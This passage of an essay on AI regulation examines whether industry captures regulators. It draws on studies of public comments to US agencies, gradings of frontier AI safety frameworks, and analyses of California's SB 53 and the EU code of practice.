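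### What research on influence has found

Researchers can look for capture by examining what companies tell regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates and attachments they could not process, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, after testing the method against comments they had labelled by hand.

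Businesses supplied less technical material than most other organisations in a test of "information capture", the theory that companies gain control by flooding a regulator with such material. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations produced 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups.

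Tran and colleagues find little support for information capture through public comments alone. This conclusion is sound but narrow, and they note that companies also have great advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Counting citations may also miss the knowledge that matters most here. When a developer describes an unpublished test of its own model, it has no outside source to cite and officials can't look the result up, so the most influential comment could be one without citations.

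Evidence on how comments affect final rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues review earlier studies which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence. They also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court, so a citation is poor evidence that the comment persuaded the agency.

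Influence can also come before any draft exists, when legislators form their first idea of what AI is and what regulating it would mean. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies this stage and codes six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 to identify the assumptions that dominated them. Comparing successive drafts would miss this influence, because the assumptions would already be in the first draft.

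### How to tell capture from persuasion

Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a regulator is not necessarily captured just because its rule matches what an industry wants. Suppose, hypothetically, that a captured authority would adopt an industry text nine times in ten, and an honest authority with little expertise would adopt it six times in ten. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of authority equally likely should raise the probability of capture only from 50% to 60% after seeing an adoption.

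Better evidence would come from cases where an authority open to persuasion would act differently from a captured one. An authority open to persuasion changes its text for reasons it can check, takes the same reasons seriously when they come from a critic, and rejects industry requests when the reasons for them are weak. A captured authority makes concessions that its own experts advised against, or gives reasons only after the decision. To tell which happened, outsiders need dated drafts, the comments and meeting records behind each change, and the recommendations of people with no stake in the industry.

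Inman Grant's standards look like persuasion by this test. She published her reasons, allowed exceptions for encrypted services, and kept the scanning duty that the associations had resisted most. The removal of audits from SB 53 looks less like persuasion. The governor's own experts had favoured third-party evaluations, and legislators deleted the audit section shortly before the final vote. There was also a legitimate reason to delete it, since almost no qualified auditors existed. Records of private meetings would help decide between these readings, and critics have been asking for such records for the EU code and EN 18286.

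### How good the adopted frameworks are

Capture would matter less if the frameworks were strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully and firmly it addressed that criterion, so "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

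Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero for looking for unknown kinds of risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores were likely because their criteria came from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve already had on each criterion.

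The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best provisions would have scored 75% there, compared with a median of 20%. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, it would have scored only 39%. Authorities leave thresholds to developers on the assumption that developers know best, but that is harder to defend when even the industry's best practices score lowest in this area. Officials wouldn't necessarily do better, since the whole field may lack the science. But the scores suggest that officials could safely demand more on governance, where they can borrow from older industries.

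The study is limited because it graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a company could score well for having a threshold that was far too high. Its researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They also graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still included a pledge to pause that the company later dropped.

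A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F each. The order at the top is similar to that in the earlier study but only weakly confirms it, because the institute took its indicators and much of its evidence for this part from SaferAI. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models.

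The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The new state laws only partly replace that system, since they let a developer rewrite its framework.

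### What the laws would improve

A framework that scored 8% could probably satisfy SB 53 if it described some approach to each required subject, because the law sets no standard for those approaches. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) graded the law itself against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It described the law as providing "disclosure of intentions" and concluded that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because of its mandatory audits and limits on deployment. The grades depend on principles that the paper's author chose, but the text of the law supports the criticism.

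SB 53's fines may also apply to the weaker of a company's safety documents. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the separate framework the company had published for SB 53, so California probably cannot enforce the document that scored 34%.

xAI's framework shows how little a duty to follow one's own rules can achieve. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, that its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities in July 2025, and that the final framework of August omitted them. SB 53 was not yet law. Had it been in force, and had the draft been xAI's published framework, the company could still have removed the thresholds as long as it published its reasons.

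The EU code addresses more of the weaknesses the graders found. It requires measurable tiers, outside evaluators and clear responsibility for risk inside the company, and the AI Office has discouraged comparisons with competitors' models. A company that fully followed the code should score well above the 2025 median. But outsiders may not be able to confirm this, because signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office but don't always have to publish them. Mistral signed the code but received an F. Its framework may be poor, or it may be decent but available only to the AI Office.

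A regulator that wants stricter rules could require every large developer to match the best governance provisions in its competitors' frameworks. One such provision is a senior officer responsible for risk, which Anthropic documents in detail and most of the other companies don't mention. A company would struggle to call such a rule unworkable when a rival already has it in its own framework. This approach works less well for thresholds, because there is little good practice to copy.
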